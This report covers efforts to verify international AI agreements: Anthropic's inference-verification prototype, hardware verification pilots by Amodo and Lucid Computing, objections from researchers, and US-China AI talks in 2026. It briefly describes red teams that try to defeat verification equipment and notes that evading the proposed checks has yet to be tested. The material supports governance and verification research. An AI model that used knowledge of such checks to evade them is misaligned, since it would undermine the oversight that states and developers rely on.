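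On 19 October Anthropic reported that a prototype running on its regular service checks that outputs come from specific weights. It had also begun to sign all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless error. The company now calls the project "inference verification", because several methods short of a mathematical proof could provide high assurance.

The prototype addresses only part of what a treaty would need. It helps Anthropic detect intruders in its own systems, but a foreign inspector would have to detect cheating by Anthropic or its government. Outsiders also have only the company's description of the results.

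Two smaller trials are closer to the treaty problem. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a separate team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. A rack holds at most dozens of such chips, while the hypothetical training run would need 38,000.

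### Objections

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, doubt that AI can follow the nuclear example closely. Missile inspectors relied on physical measurements that other experts could repeat, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. AI also changes quickly, while treaties take a long time to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control and discuss starting with confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research.

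This objection is weaker against limits on the size of training runs, because chips and electricity can be measured. But the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Baker and colleagues admit that it is still unclear which technical rules would make AI safer, so a state could comply with every rule and still build a dangerous model.

Verification could also cause harm. Taps and sensors might leak the secrets they are supposed to protect, and some proposed devices could block forbidden computations, which would give whoever controlled them great power. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such step. Coe and Vaynman's argument about weapons inspections also applies here, since a state that uses the same data centres for its military may refuse checks even if it is complying.

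Some of the basic testing is also missing, though Lucid's trial is an early step. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed trying to evade the proposed checks and developing tamper-proof hardware as future work.

An agreement might also be unnecessary if export controls and good security preserved a large American lead. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Such a lead looks doubtful after CAISI's tests in April 2026, which put DeepSeek's best model only about eight months behind American ones.

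### What governments have agreed and funded

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter about automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026).

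In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two countries had kept chip export controls out of the preparatory talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

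Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but that neither side explained how this would work. None of the reported terms requires either country to declare its data centres or admit inspectors.

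Five days later, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers published a study of possible checks, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

That research appears to receive little public money. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a dedicated verification project within a future US government AI programme. Amodo describes the team that attacks Lucid's equipment as "government-funded" but doesn't name the government.
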